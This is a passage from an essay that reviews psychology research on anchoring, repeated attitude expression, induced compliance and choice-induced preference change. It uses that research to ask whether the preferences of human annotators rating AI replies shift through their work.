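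An auction didn't remove the effect of the first number either. In groups of six to eight, the three people who asked for the least money heard the noise, and each was paid the fourth-lowest asking price. People who had first considered 10 cents asked for an average of 38 cents to hear 30 seconds of noise, and people who had first considered $1 asked for $1.32. Trading brought asking prices within each group closer together, as it had with Tufano's drink, but the gap between the 10-cent and $1 groups remained.

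Later numbers had less influence than the first. 44 students considered payments of 10, 50 and 90 cents for listening to three different noises. Those who started at 10 cents and ended at 90 asked for 45 cents to hear the last noise, while those who started at 90 and ended at 10 asked for 63. If people had treated the numbers as information, the order shouldn't have mattered.

Some of this evidence lends some support to the separation claim. The random number changed people's prices for the noise but not where they ranked it among other annoyances, such as missing a bus. The first payment people considered also didn't significantly change how many preferred the noise to having a finger squeezed in a vice. So a person's price for the noise can shift a good deal while her dislike of it stays much the same.

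Annotators mostly compare replies and don't price them, but the last experiment found that arbitrary numbers can influence choices that involve no prices. The researchers asked 59 people whether they would rather drink a mixture of vinegar and Gatorade or hear the noise, which would last one minute for half of them and three minutes for the other half. Everyone then made a long series of choices between drinks and noises. On average, people in the one-minute group preferred the noise if it lasted up to 82 seconds, and people in the three-minute group preferred it up to 162 seconds. If the noise lasted two minutes, a typical member of the first group would choose the drink and a typical member of the second would choose the noise. An annotator makes the same kind of trade-off when she decides how many extra words a little warmth is worth, and the first examples she sees might influence her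 decisions for a long time.

The usual strength of such effects is less certain. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, 2012) found very weak effects for ordinary products and none for lotteries. *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (Maniadis, Tufano and List, 2014) repeated the noise experiment and found a much weaker effect than the original had. Tufano had also tried to influence his students with numbers before they priced the vinegar drink, with no significant effect. He suspected that his yes-or-no questions were the reason, but the drink-or-noise experiment used similar questions and found a large effect.

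It would therefore be unwise to assume that a random number can triple what people will pay. The evidence for shaping in markets doesn't depend on these results, though, because prices in Tufano's markets diverged even though his numbers had no effect on anyone.

### Hard choices and steadier preferences

Experience, like prices and penalties, can steady people's preferences. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, give the example of a man about to buy his first pushchair. He notices that some are heavy and some light, but can't tell whether to want the stability of a heavy one or the easier handling of a light one. A mother who has owned a heavy pushchair is sure she wants a light one.

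The mother seems to have discovered something, because pushing a heavy pushchair around taught her what one is like to use. The traders in most of the auction experiments learned only prices and whether they had made a sale. It is easier to believe that people discover their preferences through practice when they live with the results of their choices. An annotator who picks the better of two replies to a stranger's question rarely finds out whether the reply helped.

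Hoeffler and Ariely tested which parts of experience matter by giving 84 students one of four introductions to a set of unpleasant noises, which differed in loudness, length and the points they earned. One group only read descriptions of the noises, and a second also heard them. A third group chose between pairs in which one option was plainly better, and then heard the noise they had picked. The fourth did the same with pairs that required a sacrifice, such as accepting a louder noise for more points. Everyone then compared all 45 pairs from a new set of ten noises.

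Preferences stabilized fastest among the students who had faced real trade-offs. In two further studies, making a choice and making repeated choices also made people's choices more stable, along with what they reported about their preferences. Hoeffler and Ariely conclude that people often construct their preferences when a subject is new to them, and that these preferences settle with experience.

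Annotators repeatedly make difficult comparisons, so we should expect them to become more consistent and more confident even if nobody teaches them a rule. A company that judges its training by its annotators' consistency will tend to see improvement whether the annotators have discovered preferences they already had or formed new ones.

The market experiments suggest a better test. A company could randomly split new annotators into two groups and show one group worked examples that favour short replies and the other worked examples that favour warm ones. Both groups would then compare the same replies for a month, without an answer key and without seeing each other's judgments. If the groups ended up with the same preferences, that would be evidence that the annotators had preferences the examples had not given them. If each group became more consistent but the two still differed, some of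 their preferences would have come from the examples.

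## Stating the same attitude many times

An annotator could also influence herself by stating the same preference many times. Suppose she spends a day saying which of two replies she prefers, and nobody gives her a rule, an example or an answer key. By evening she has picked the shorter reply two hundred times and has learned nothing new about short replies. She may now give that answer faster, or call short replies much better when that morning she would have called them slightly better. She may feel that length matters more than she used to think. Or she may now prefer long replies.

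If people switched sides after stating an attitude many times, that would be hard to reconcile with the claim that training changes how they express preferences but not their values. Faster answers are compatible with that claim. More extreme answers and greater reported importance are harder to classify, because they could come from a stronger value or from a new way of reporting the same one.

### Faster answers on the same side

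Psychologists call the ease with which an evaluation comes to mind its *accessibility*, and usually measure it by how fast a person answers. Powell and Fazio (1984) had people state their attitudes to different sets of issues zero, one, three or six times, then timed their answers to a further question about each issue. The more often people had stated an attitude, the faster they answered, and most of the gain in speed came from the first time they stated it. Powell and Fazio found no effect of repetition on which attitudes people reported or how extreme those attitudes were.

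People act more consistently on attitudes that come to mind easily, so speed alone affects behavior. The woman who reviews insurance letters may like brevity no more than she did a year ago. But if "too long" is the first thing she thinks when she opens an email, her preference for brevity will affect more of what she writes. In the earlier notation, this is a change in f but not in v.

Downing, Judd and Brauer (1992), in *Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Extremity*, doubted that repetition affects only speed. Powell and Fazio's participants gave all their answers on rating scales, so they might have remembered roughly which number they circled and circled a similar one again. That is plausible, since people can remember their answers for much longer than one session. Rettig and Struminskaya (2023), in *Memory Effects in Online Panel Surveys*, found that some members of a German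 survey panel remembered their answers from the previous round.

In their first experiment, Downing and colleagues gave 150 students a questionnaire on issues such as nuclear power and capital punishment, some of which came up several times. Half the students rated each issue on 9-point scales. The other half only circled one of two words, such as "good" or "bad". Everyone then rated most issues once on a 29-point scale from "oppose" to "support", and answered timed questions on a computer. Before the timed questions, each student had stated an attitude zero, one, two, four or six times, depending on the issue.

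Repetition made both groups answer faster. Students who had circled words took an average of 1.18 seconds on issues they had not yet been asked about and 1.05 seconds on issues they had been asked about six times. The gain appeared only in the first round of computer questions, perhaps because by the second round everybody had just answered a question about every issue.

The students who had circled words gave more extreme ratings for the issues they had repeated, a significant trend that was absent among those who had circled numbers. But the difference between the two groups' trends was only marginally significant (p = 0.08), so it is less certain that the format mattered. Hardly anyone changed sides, and on average 94% of a student's answers about an issue were on the side they chose most often.

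A student with no opinion on offshore drilling still had to circle "good" or "bad", and may have stuck to that side afterwards. Downing and colleagues therefore had 61 other students say aloud, in their own words, how they felt about each issue, and told them that they could say they had no strong feelings. These students then used the same 29-point scale, on which either end is 14 steps from the midpoint:

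| Times the student had stated the attitude aloud | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the midpoint | 7.98 | 7.78 | 8.20 | 9.08 |

Stating an attitude five times moved the average rating about one step closer to the extreme, while stating it once had no effect. The spoken answers also seemed to become a little more extreme and include less explanation, although neither trend quite reached significance. Someone who begins with "I'm for gun control, but it depends on the details" might say only "I'm for it" by the fifth time.

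Fazio still suspected that only neutral people were becoming more extreme, and he and Powell later found some evidence for this. Norris (2011), in *Real or Artifact?*, replies that neutral people simply have the most room to move. On a 9-point scale, a person who starts at 5 can move four steps toward an extreme, while a person who starts at 8 can move only one. Even if Fazio is right, annotators could still become more extreme, because many pairs of replies are almost equally good, and an annotator who has to pick one is in the same position as the student with no opinion on drilling.

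Norris describes a 1991 study in which people who repeatedly stated their attitude to a ban on nuclear tests became more extreme about related issues too, but not about unrelated ones. So in the transfer test, a person's answers to other questions can change even if nobody has taught them anything.

Roese and Olson (1994), in *Attitude Importance as a Function of Repeated Attitude Expression*, found that people who had stated an attitude repeatedly rated it as more important to them. They suggested that people partly infer how much they care about something from how easily their opinion comes to mind. If so, an annotator might notice how quickly she spots a wordy reply and conclude that wordiness bothers her a great deal. This new belief about her values could be wrong, but she might well act on it.

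### Saying it to other people

Groups of people who already agree usually hold more extreme views after a discussion than before it. Psychologists had attributed this to what people hear from one another, such as new arguments or signs that others share their opinion, but people in a discussion also repeat themselves.

In *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions*, Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) separated speaking from listening. They formed 35 groups of four students who were broadly on the same side of five issues. Each student had 15 paired meetings, and in each meeting both students had 30 seconds to give an opinion on an assigned issue while the other listened. Under this schedule, how often a student spoke about an issue was almost independent of how often the student heard about it.

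Each additional statement a student made moved their final rating 0.09 steps further from the midpoint of a 29-point scale, so six statements moved it about half a step. Hearing more statements had no reliable effect, but hearing from one more person added 0.21 steps, a result just short of significance. Listening therefore probably matters too, but some of the apparent group persuasion comes from people persuading themselves by stating their own views.

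The researchers then transcribed the conversations in 16 groups and found that speaking had a larger effect when students picked up one another's arguments (a correlation of 0.62). They had chosen groups where the effect of speaking was especially large or small, which tends to inflate a correlation, so they ran an experiment to check the finding.

This time groups of three talked fairly freely for 16 minutes, and two members had to keep bringing up certain issues. In half of the groups, the third member was secretly told to reuse the others' arguments, with phrases like "As Jennifer pointed out earlier". In the other half, the third member was told to avoid doing so. Each additional statement moved a speaker's rating by 0.44 steps in the groups where the third member was told to reuse arguments, and by 0.14 steps in the others.

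That difference became significant only when the researchers excluded one group, whose members had said "I don't know anything about this issue" at least 30 times. The students also largely chose how often to speak, so some may have spoken more because their views were already hardening. Still, the result is believable. Brauer and colleagues think that when somebody repeats a person's argument, that person feels validated and concludes the argument must have been good.

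### More certain or more in favour

All of these shifts were movements along a numbered scale, and there are at least two ways to explain them. One is that people come to hold a more extreme view. Norris illustrates this with made-up numbers for someone who is asked about Timex watches. She is fairly sure that they are inexpensive (a weight of 0.80), less sure that they are trendy (0.60), and has a vague idea that the battery doesn't last (0.30, counted against them). Her evaluation is

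0.80 + 0.60 − 0.30 = 1.10

The next time somebody asks, she also remembers that she liked the watches. This verdict is mildly positive (0.80) and she gives it little weight (0.20), but it still raises the total:

(0.20 × 0.80) + 0.80 + 0.60 − 0.30 = 1.26

After many repetitions, she gives more weight to her earlier verdict and to the facts that fit it, and she has almost forgotten the battery. The total is now 2.35. She has learned nothing about watches, but v has changed because she counted her own opinion as evidence for itself.

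The other explanation is that she has become more certain and reports her certainty as liking, which would be a change in f. On a scale from 1 ("dislike") to 7 ("like"), a 7 is supposed to mean she likes the watches a lot, but she might take it to mean she definitely likes them, even if only mildly. Stating a view repeatedly makes people surer of it, so people who read the scale this way would move towards its ends even if they liked the watches no more than before.

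These explanations are hard to separate using political attitudes, because nobody knows how strongly a person favours gun control. It is easier with colours, which Downing and colleagues had already used in a third experiment. They showed 55 students Chinese characters in shades from pure red through purple to pure blue. Each character appeared three, five or eight times in the same shade, and the students named its colour every time. Afterwards they saw the characters in black and marked the colour they remembered on a 9-point scale from red to blue. The more often they had named a character's colour, the closer they placed it to pure red or pure blue. The task didn't involve the students' values, so a more extreme rating needn't reflect a stronger value.

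Norris repeated this experiment with 611 students and also asked how confident they were about each colour. Half rated their confidence immediately after rating each colour, and the other half after rating all the colours. If people were confusing the colour question with a question about confidence, asking the two together should have made the difference clear. The order did not change the effect of repetition, which counts against the idea that people misread the scale, though students who fill in many questionnaires may not notice such a subtle hint.

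The second experiment, with 293 students, was a better test. Some students again used a numbered scale, while others picked the colour they remembered from a row of nine patches in the shades used in the experiment. They could hardly have mistaken a coloured patch for a level of confidence. The table shows how far the average answer was from the middle of each scale, where a distance of 4 means pure red or pure blue.

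| | Named 3 times | 5 times | 8 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, numbers | 2.37 | 2.46 | 2.54 |
| Second experiment, numbers | 2.53 | 2.59 | 2.65 |
| Second experiment, coloured patches | 2.66 | 2.61 | 2.62 |

Repetition made answers more extreme on the number scale but not on the patch scale, although the difference between the two scales was only just significant. Confidence rose with repetition on both scales. This is what one would expect if repetition makes people more certain and a vague scale leads them to express that certainty as more extreme answers.

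Norris concludes that misreading the scale is part of the explanation but that memories probably changed as well. Even the students who used patches remembered the colours as more extreme than they were, averaging 2.63 when the true figure was 2.31. But they exaggerated no more after eight repetitions than after three, so the exaggeration is weak evidence that repetition changed their memories. Norris suggests that the change may already have been complete after three. The experiment can't show this because it had no group that named each colour only once, and people may simply remember a reddish purple as red even without repetition.

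For colours, then, the growth in extremity seems to come mostly from how people use the scale. Attitudes may be different because, as Norris points out, an attitude combines many features of an object, as in the watch example, which gives repetition more ways to change it. To test this, Norris proposes asking for attitudes on a scale of faces from a frown to a smile, which people would be less likely to read as degrees of certainty.

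### Answering the same survey for years

These experiments lasted a single session, and Downing and colleagues expected the effects to fade. Survey researchers often interview the same people repeatedly, so they have looked at much longer periods. They worry about *panel conditioning*, where people answer differently because they have taken part before. According to *Panel Conditioning*, a review of the evidence, the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld had noticed by 1940 that repeated interviews can affect people's opinions and behaviour. *Panel Conditioning in Longitudinal Social Science Surveys* argues that social scientists should worry about it more than they do.

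*Monitoring Attitudes Over Time* (2025) examines whether interviews make people think about the topics they cover, so that researchers' own questions cause some of the change they record. In the usual version, the *cognitive stimulus hypothesis*, someone who has never thought much about immigration answers a survey, then talks to friends about it or pays more attention to the news. By the next interview she has a settled opinion, so her answers should be more consistent, and related questions should measure her attitude more accurately.

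Pennay, Slamowicz and Lavrakas (2024), in *Investigating the effects of panel conditioning on the measurement of attitudes*, looked for these improvements in an Australian panel whose members had answered the same questions about social cohesion in four rounds. Over time, the questions measured two of five attitudes more accurately and one less accurately, with no significant change for the other two. Across 33 questions, people were almost as likely to become less consistent as more consistent. Pennay and colleagues found little support for the hypothesis, and they warn that people can become more consistent for mundane reasons, such as repeating old answers to get through the questionnaire.

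On 13 questions where some answers look better than others, the panel members moved slightly towards the answers that look good. Survey researchers had hoped for the opposite, that people who grow used to a panel would become more willing to admit to unflattering views. Pennay and colleagues suggest that the shift may have happened because people come to feel that they belong to the panel. Events in Australia between the rounds could also have changed some of these answers. But if belonging is the explanation, it should apply at least as strongly to annotators, who also have colleagues and an employer.

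American data also suggest that most attitudes stay the same across a few interviews. Vaisey and Kiley (2021) describe their earlier analysis of 183 questions from the General Social Survey, which interviewed some people repeatedly between 2006 and 2014. They used a person's first two answers to a question to predict the third. If people change their minds lastingly, the second answer should predict the third better than the first does. If their answers only vary around a settled opinion, the first two should predict the third equally well.

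About 40% of the questions showed no sign of lasting change, and most of the others showed only weak signs. Some questions about gay rights were exceptions. If the first interview had led many people to form new opinions, their second answers should have been clearly better predictors, but usually they weren't. This method would miss a change that shifted everyone's opinions equally in the same direction. Still, the results are fairly good evidence that a few interviews, years apart, don't change most people's opinions much.

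### Hundreds of comparisons a day

Applying these findings to annotators is extrapolation. People in these experiments usually stated an attitude no more than six or eight times, and people in the surveys answered a few times over several years. An annotator may make hundreds of similar comparisons in a day and return the next morning. She also sees new replies each time, so she repeats a reason, such as "this one is shorter", rather than a verdict on one object. The effects may level off after the first few repetitions, as the gain in speed did in Powell and Fazio's study, or they may keep growing.

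She will most likely become faster at stating her preference and more certain of it. She will probably stay on the same side, since hardly any of the students switched sides. If she begins the month with a slight preference for short replies, she is unlikely to end it preferring long ones just because she has repeated that preference.

She may also come to express her preference more strongly, especially if she has only marked which reply is better, because she then has no earlier rating to stick to when a later form asks for one. Even without ratings, greater certainty could affect what the system learns, because the usual preference model treats steadier choices as a stronger preference.

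The effect is likely to be larger if an annotator discusses her reasons with colleagues, because they will repeat her arguments back to her. It may also affect related judgments, such as her opinion of long meetings. If she had no preference before, having to choose may give her one.

It is unclear whether any of this would last. The fading that Downing and colleagues expected requires people to stop repeating themselves, but a full-time annotator stops only on evenings and weekends. The surveys are reassuring about the effect of occasional questions, but they provide little evidence about the effect of daily ones.

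A company could check for a real change much as Norris used coloured patches. Before the job and again after a month, it could give the annotator a long message to a friend and ask her to cut it to the length she would actually send. A word count is harder to confuse with confidence than a rating from 1 to 7. If her ratings of short replies became more extreme but she still cut the message to about the same length, she probably became surer of her preference without it growing stronger. If she cut much more the second time, repetition changed more than her use of the scale, though she might only have picked up a habit of cutting.

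## Arguing for a view one does not hold

Suppose an annotator prefers long replies, but the company tells her to favour short ones. She now spends the day stating a preference she doesn't have, and she may also have to explain in writing why the short reply is better. Psychologists have studied a similar situation, called *induced compliance*, since the 1950s. They get people to say something they don't believe, and afterwards ask them what they believe.

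### One dollar or twenty

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, Festinger and Carlsmith (1959) had 71 male students at Stanford do an hour of deliberately dull work. Each student spent half an hour repeatedly filling a tray with 12 spools and emptying it, then another half hour turning 48 square pegs a quarter turn at a time.

The experimenter then claimed that an assistant usually told the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable, but couldn't come that day. He offered some of the students $1 to fill in, and others $20. The "next participant" was an undergraduate working for the researchers. She mentioned that a friend had found the experiment boring, and most students assured her that it was very interesting.

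Afterwards an interviewer asked the students for their opinions, supposedly for the psychology department's review of its experiments. The interviewer didn't know which students had taken money. A control group went to the interview without having praised the tasks to anyone. The table gives average ratings on scales from −5 to +5, with 20 students in each group.

| | Control group | $1 | $20 |
|---|---|---|---|
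| How enjoyable the tasks were | −0.45 | +1.35 | −0.05 |
| Wish to take part in a similar experiment | −0.62 | +1.20 | −0.25 |

The $1 group found the tasks significantly more enjoyable than either other group did. The differences in the second row were in the same direction but not significant at the usual 5% level.

Festinger and Carlsmith reported leaving out 11 students, seven from the $1 group and four from the $20 group. Some had guessed the purpose of the study or refused the money. Two had told the woman the truth, and one had demanded her phone number so he could explain later. Students who resisted saying the tasks were fun were probably also less likely to come to believe it, so leaving them out may have exaggerated the effect.

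### Three explanations

Festinger explained the result by *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort of holding thoughts that don't fit together. The student knows that he found the tasks dull and that he told somebody they were fun. His reasons for saying so, such as the money, do fit with what he said. If D stands for the total weight of the thoughts that clash with his statement and C for the total weight of those that fit it, the discomfort depends on

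D / (D + C)

Suppose D is 4. If being paid $1 gives the student a C of 1, the ratio is 4/5, or 0.8. If being paid $20 gives him a C of 6, the ratio is 4/10, or 0.4. He can't take back what he said, but he can decide that the pegs were quite interesting, and he has more need to do so if he was paid $1.

The psychologist Daryl Bem thought no discomfort was necessary. According to his *self-perception* theory, people often work out their own attitudes as an onlooker would, from what they do and the circumstances. An onlooker who hears a man praise a task for $1 will assume he means it, but if the man is paid $20, the onlooker will assume he wants the money. *Attitudes as Object-Evaluation Associations* describes Bem as treating attitudes as explanations of past behaviour, with little power to determine what people do. If that were true of annotators' preferences, the separation claim would have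 little to apply to, because there would be little behind their answers.

The third explanation is *self-persuasion*. Somebody who has to argue for higher tuition fees searches her memory for points in favour and ignores the rest. She finds more of them than she expected, and they come to mind first when she next considers the question. Festinger and Carlsmith describe work in which Irving Janis and Bert King found that people who improvised a speech against their own opinion moved further towards the position it defended than people who heard the speech or read out a prepared one.

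Festinger and Carlsmith checked whether the $1 students had argued harder. They recorded the conversations, and two raters who didn't know how much each student was paid scored them on five features, including how persuasive the student was. The $20 group scored slightly higher on all five, so extra effort can't explain why the $1 group changed more.

All three explanations can be applied to the annotator who likes long replies:

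| What she does | Dissonance | Self-perception | Self-persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks short replies as better, for pay and under instruction | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Writes arguments for short replies, for pay and under instruction | Little change | Little change | Change |
| Freely chooses to write such arguments, for almost nothing | Change | Change | Change |

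Under the first two explanations, her wage and her instructions make her less likely to change her mind. They give her a good reason for what she says, so she feels little conflict and has no need to conclude that she likes short replies. Self-persuasion can still change her mind, because a good argument for brevity can convince her even if the company paid her to think of it.

### An essay in favour of higher fees

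Later researchers mostly varied how much choice people had instead of how much they were paid. In the standard version, students write an essay against their own position. The experimenter reminds some of them that they are free to refuse and tells the others to begin. Students who were reminded have less of an excuse for writing the essay, like the student who took only $1, so dissonance theory and self-perception theory both predict that their views will change more.

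In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) tested this on a much larger scale. They based their design on a 1983 experiment by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper, in which students wrote in favour of banning alcohol on campus. That experiment had only ten students per group, and the effect of choice was 2.4 standard deviations, compared with about 0.4 for a typical effect in social psychology.

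The new study recruited 4,898 students through 39 laboratories in 19 countries. Nearly all the laboratories used a rise in tuition fees as the topic, but one in Norway used harder exams and one in Iran used classes at 6 a.m. Most students had given their opinion of the policy in a survey at least a week earlier.

In the laboratory, the students read that a university committee was collecting arguments and had already heard enough against the policy. Two groups then had up to five minutes to write three short paragraphs in its favour. One of these groups could refuse, and its members signed a form confirming that they understood the task. A third group could also refuse, but wrote about other policies that the committee might examine. The main analysis included 3,822 students after exclusions.

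| | Wrote in favour, free to refuse | Wrote in favour, under instruction | Wrote about other policies, free to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to decline (1 to 9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support for the policy afterwards (1 to 9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change since the earlier survey | +1.00 | +0.97 | +0.47 |
| Felt conflicted while writing (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

Support for the policy rose by about half a point more among students who argued for it than among students who wrote about something else. Being free to refuse made no detectable difference. Vaidis and colleagues' main tests compared the students who wrote about something else only with those who were free to refuse. But the extra half point among students who were told to argue for the policy is about six times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

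The instructed students most resemble annotators, and their views shifted even though they had been told what to argue. But hardly any students came to agree with the position in their essays. Support started at about 1.6 on a scale where 1 means strong disagreement, and it was still below 3 afterwards.

Self-persuasion explains these results most simply, because both groups that argued for the policy had to think of reasons for it. Self-perception predicts an effect of choice that didn't appear, and it doesn't explain why these groups felt more conflicted and uncomfortable than the other students. Dissonance can explain the discomfort, but among the students free to refuse, those who felt worse ended up less favourable to the policy. Perhaps the students most opposed to the policy found the essay most unpleasant to write and were also the hardest to persuade. Vaidis and colleagues don't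 rule out either dissonance or self-persuasion. Their design can't separate the two, because everyone who contradicted their own opinion also had to think of arguments.

It is also unclear whether the half point reflects a change of belief. A student who has just listed three advantages of higher fees may have remembered something relevant, or she may feel awkward ticking "strongly disagree" a minute later. Three further questions, including one about the policy's disadvantages, gave the same pattern, so the result doesn't depend on the wording of one item. But the students answered straight after writing, and nobody asked them again a week later.

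### Did the instructed students feel free?

The psychologists Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones objected that the instructed students had not felt forced. The students' average rating of 4.44 is close to the middle of the scale, so they may have felt free enough to experience dissonance too. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues replied for the replication team in *When Replication Fails* (2024) that nine earlier studies had reported even higher ratings in their low-choice groups, and that researchers had counted all nine as support for the theory.

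Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024), in *From the illusion of choice to actual control*, reanalysed the data by how free each student reported feeling, regardless of their assigned group. Among the students who argued for the policy, only those who reported a high degree of freedom had moved towards it. If feeling free caused the shift, annotators who feel they have no say in the rules may be less likely to change their values.

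But the strength of a student's original opinion could also be the cause. Sleegers and colleagues point out that someone who strongly opposes higher fees may both feel less free while defending them and be harder to persuade. They add that among students who wrote about other policies, those who felt freer changed less, and it isn't clear how dissonance theory would explain that. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence. Reminding students that they could refuse raised their sense of freedom by two points but didn't change their attitudes.

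It is also hard to say how free annotators feel. The company decides which reply they should favour, but they applied for the job and can leave it.

The older evidence that choice matters is weaker than one would expect from the number of studies. The 104 earlier studies that Sleegers and colleagues examined had an average of about 17 people per group. A study needs 86 per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of typical size, and the largest had 70. None of the researchers had registered their plans in advance, which makes it easier to mistake chance findings for real ones.

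The Harmon-Joneses also suggested that a short, unrelated task before the essay might have weakened the effect. Sleegers and colleagues answered that people are nearly always doing something beforehand, so an effect this fragile would rarely occur in ordinary life. Their reply seems fair, and it applies to annotators, who go from one task to the next all day.

Annotators also work in many countries, so it would help to know whether culture matters. Vaidis and colleagues found no significant differences between laboratories. *Influence of Self-Construal and Culture on Cognitive Dissonance* describes a plan to test, with the same data, whether the effects vary with national culture and with how people define themselves.

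### Why some changes last

*Maintenance and Decay of Past Behavior Influences* (Albarracín and McNatt, 2005) examined what people think about after they have acted. In the first experiment, a computer falsely told 109 students that they had unconsciously voted for or against introducing comprehensive exams at their university. Those who believed they had voted for the exams then reported more favourable attitudes than those who believed they had voted against them, although no one had argued for either side.

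At each of three weekly sessions, half the students also answered questions about possible effects of the exams, both good (better jobs for graduates) and bad (stress). Among students who thought they had voted in favour, those who were not asked these questions gave an average rating of 5.79 out of 10 at first and 5.81 two weeks later. The average among those who were asked fell from 5.28 to 4.31, almost the same as that of students who had received no feedback about a vote (4.26).

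Albarracín and McNatt propose that people left to themselves think of reasons that fit what they believe they did, and that these reasons keep the new attitude in place. The questions made students consider bad outcomes as well. The researchers acknowledge that the students may instead have been going along with the computer and taken the questions as permission to stop. In that case the students' attitudes may never have changed, and the result would be a good example of the return that the separation claim predicts.

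A second experiment is harder to explain that way. Fifty-two students chose one of two pens to keep and then listed four good points about it, four bad points, or two of each. Those who listed only good points were happiest with their choice, and those who listed two of each were no happier than those who listed only bad points. The reasons students listed affected their satisfaction, but they rated the pens right after making their lists, so the experiment doesn't show how long the effect lasted.

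The third study followed 434 people in an American HIV prevention trial for three months. People who had often used condoms but expected more bad than good from them came to like them less and used them less. Those who had seldom used condoms but expected mostly good results came to like them more and used them more. Attitudes again followed people's beliefs about an action, even when they had been acting differently, though nobody had assigned these beliefs at random.

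The reasons an annotator encounters at work mostly favor short answers. She reads in her guidelines that readers are busy, but she seldom hears from a reader who couldn't follow a clipped answer. She is more likely to see brevity do harm at home, when a two-line message hurts a friend. If Albarracín and McNatt are right, a preference for brevity that she acquired at work could therefore fade in her private life but persist in her annotations. She would then seem to have kept her job separate from her values, even though her opinion had changed for a while.

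### Applying a rule and defending it

If self-persuasion is the main danger, whether an annotator agrees with a rule matters less than whether her task makes her look for reasons to agree with it. She *applies* a rule if she can finish the task without finding reasons to support it, and *defends* it if she has to explain why the rule gives the right answer.

A person can follow a rule to count the words in two replies and mark the shorter one, even if she thinks the rule is foolish. The people whom Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained to judge routes by their score so far were doing much the same. Nobody asked them to argue that the route with more points was better, and they were lukewarm about the rule afterwards.

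Companies sometimes ask annotators to justify their choices, and annotators can do this by applying a rule or by defending it. An annotator who writes "Reply B has 60 words and reply A has 140, and the guidelines prefer the shorter" is only applying the rule. One who writes "Reply B is better because it respects the reader's time" is defending it, and has to imagine a reader who benefits from brevity. Designers may prefer the second kind of justification because it contains more of the annotator's thinking, but it is also much closer to the essays on tuition fees.

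Whether an annotator searches for arguments doesn't depend only on whether she has to write. An annotator who must pick "the more helpful reply for a busy reader" may look for the advantages of brevity every time, even if she only clicks a button. An annotator who has to write justifications may soon paste in the same sentence without thinking about it. She is then only repeating a statement, so one would expect at most the milder effect of repetition.

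The prediction that applying a rule changes people less than defending it still needs a direct test. No group in the 2024 replication merely applied a rule that favoured higher fees. The closest evidence is Janis and King's finding that improvising a speech changed opinions more than reading one aloud, though Festinger and Carlsmith considered the evidence that self-persuasion explains this "not altogether conclusive". The finding still suggests that a company that needs a record of reasons would influence its annotators less if they chose reasons from a prepared list than if they wrote their own.

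The size of the effect in real annotation is also unknown. The students wrote for five minutes, once, about a policy most of them strongly opposed. An annotator might write dozens of justifications a day on something she cares less about, such as reply length, so her opinion could move further. But she may also run out of new arguments within a week, which could limit the effect.

A company could ask annotators to note what the rejected reply did better, so that they collect reasons on both sides. The pen experiment suggests that even a balanced list would weaken their attachment to the reply they had picked. But this could push them too far the other way. At the end of Albarracín and McNatt's first experiment, the students cast a real ballot on the exams. Among those who had answered the questions about good and bad outcomes, 8% of the students who thought they had earlier voted for the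 exams voted for them in this ballot, compared with 44% of those who thought they had voted against.

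## Treating a choice as one's own

Psychologists have long believed that people come to like a thing more because they chose it. If so, clicking on the better of two replies could change what an annotator values, even if she never has to find arguments for her choice.

In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm devised the standard test, the *free-choice design*. Participants rate or rank a set of items, such as posters or household appliances, choose between two they placed close together, and then rate or rank the whole set again. The chosen item usually moves up and the rejected one moves down. The sum of these movements is the *spread*. For about fifty years, psychologists took the spread as evidence of cognitive dissonance, since someone who has given up a good poster may feel better if she decides it wasn't so good.

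### Spread without any change

Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, pointed out that spread can appear even if nobody's preferences change. A ranking is an imprecise measure of what a person likes, and her choice gives more information about what she likes.

Suppose 100 people all rank a Monet print 7th and a Chagall print 9th, but a little carelessly. If they ranked accurately, 75 of them would put the Monet three places above the Chagall, and the other 25 would put the Chagall one place above the Monet. The Monet's average true lead is (75 × 3 − 25 × 1) / 100 = 2 places, so the first ranking is right on average. Everyone then chooses the print they really prefer and ranks both again, this time accurately.

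| | 75 people who choose the Monet | 25 people who choose the Chagall |
|---|---|---|
| Lead of the chosen print, first ranking | 2 | −2 |
| Lead of the chosen print, second ranking | 3 | 1 |
| Spread | 1 | 3 |

The average spread is (75 × 1 + 25 × 3) / 100 = 1.5 places, although nobody has changed their mind. Some experimenters left out people who chose the lower-ranked item and compared the rest with a group that ranked everything twice without choosing. That doesn't solve the problem, because in this example the remaining 75 people have a spread of 1, while a comparison group with the same mixture of tastes has a spread of 0.

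Alós-Ferrer and Shi later showed, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, that Chen and Risen's mathematical proof doesn't hold in general. The design is still flawed, because a single example like this one is enough to show that spread can occur without a change of preference.

Chen and Risen also tested their objection. They had 80 students rank 15 art prints twice and choose between the prints they had first ranked 7th and 9th. Half made the choice before the second ranking, and their average spread was 2.20 places. The other half chose after the second ranking, and their average spread was 1.75 places, which the choice can't have caused because it hadn't happened yet. The difference between the groups was not significant. In a second experiment, 100 students knew they would receive the print they chose. The average spread was 1.94 places for those who chose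 before the second ranking and 0.94 for those who chose after it. This difference was not quite significant (p = 0.06).

They found the same flaw in a study of four-year-olds and capuchin monkeys. The children chose between two stickers, A and B, that they had rated equally, and then between the rejected sticker and a third one, C, with the same rating. They took the rejected sticker only 37% of the time, apparently because rejecting it had made it less attractive. But a child who prefers A to B must rank the stickers ABC, ACB or CAB, and only the first order puts B above C. If these orders are equally likely, a child whose preferences never changed would choose B over C a third of the time.

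### Designs that remove the flaw

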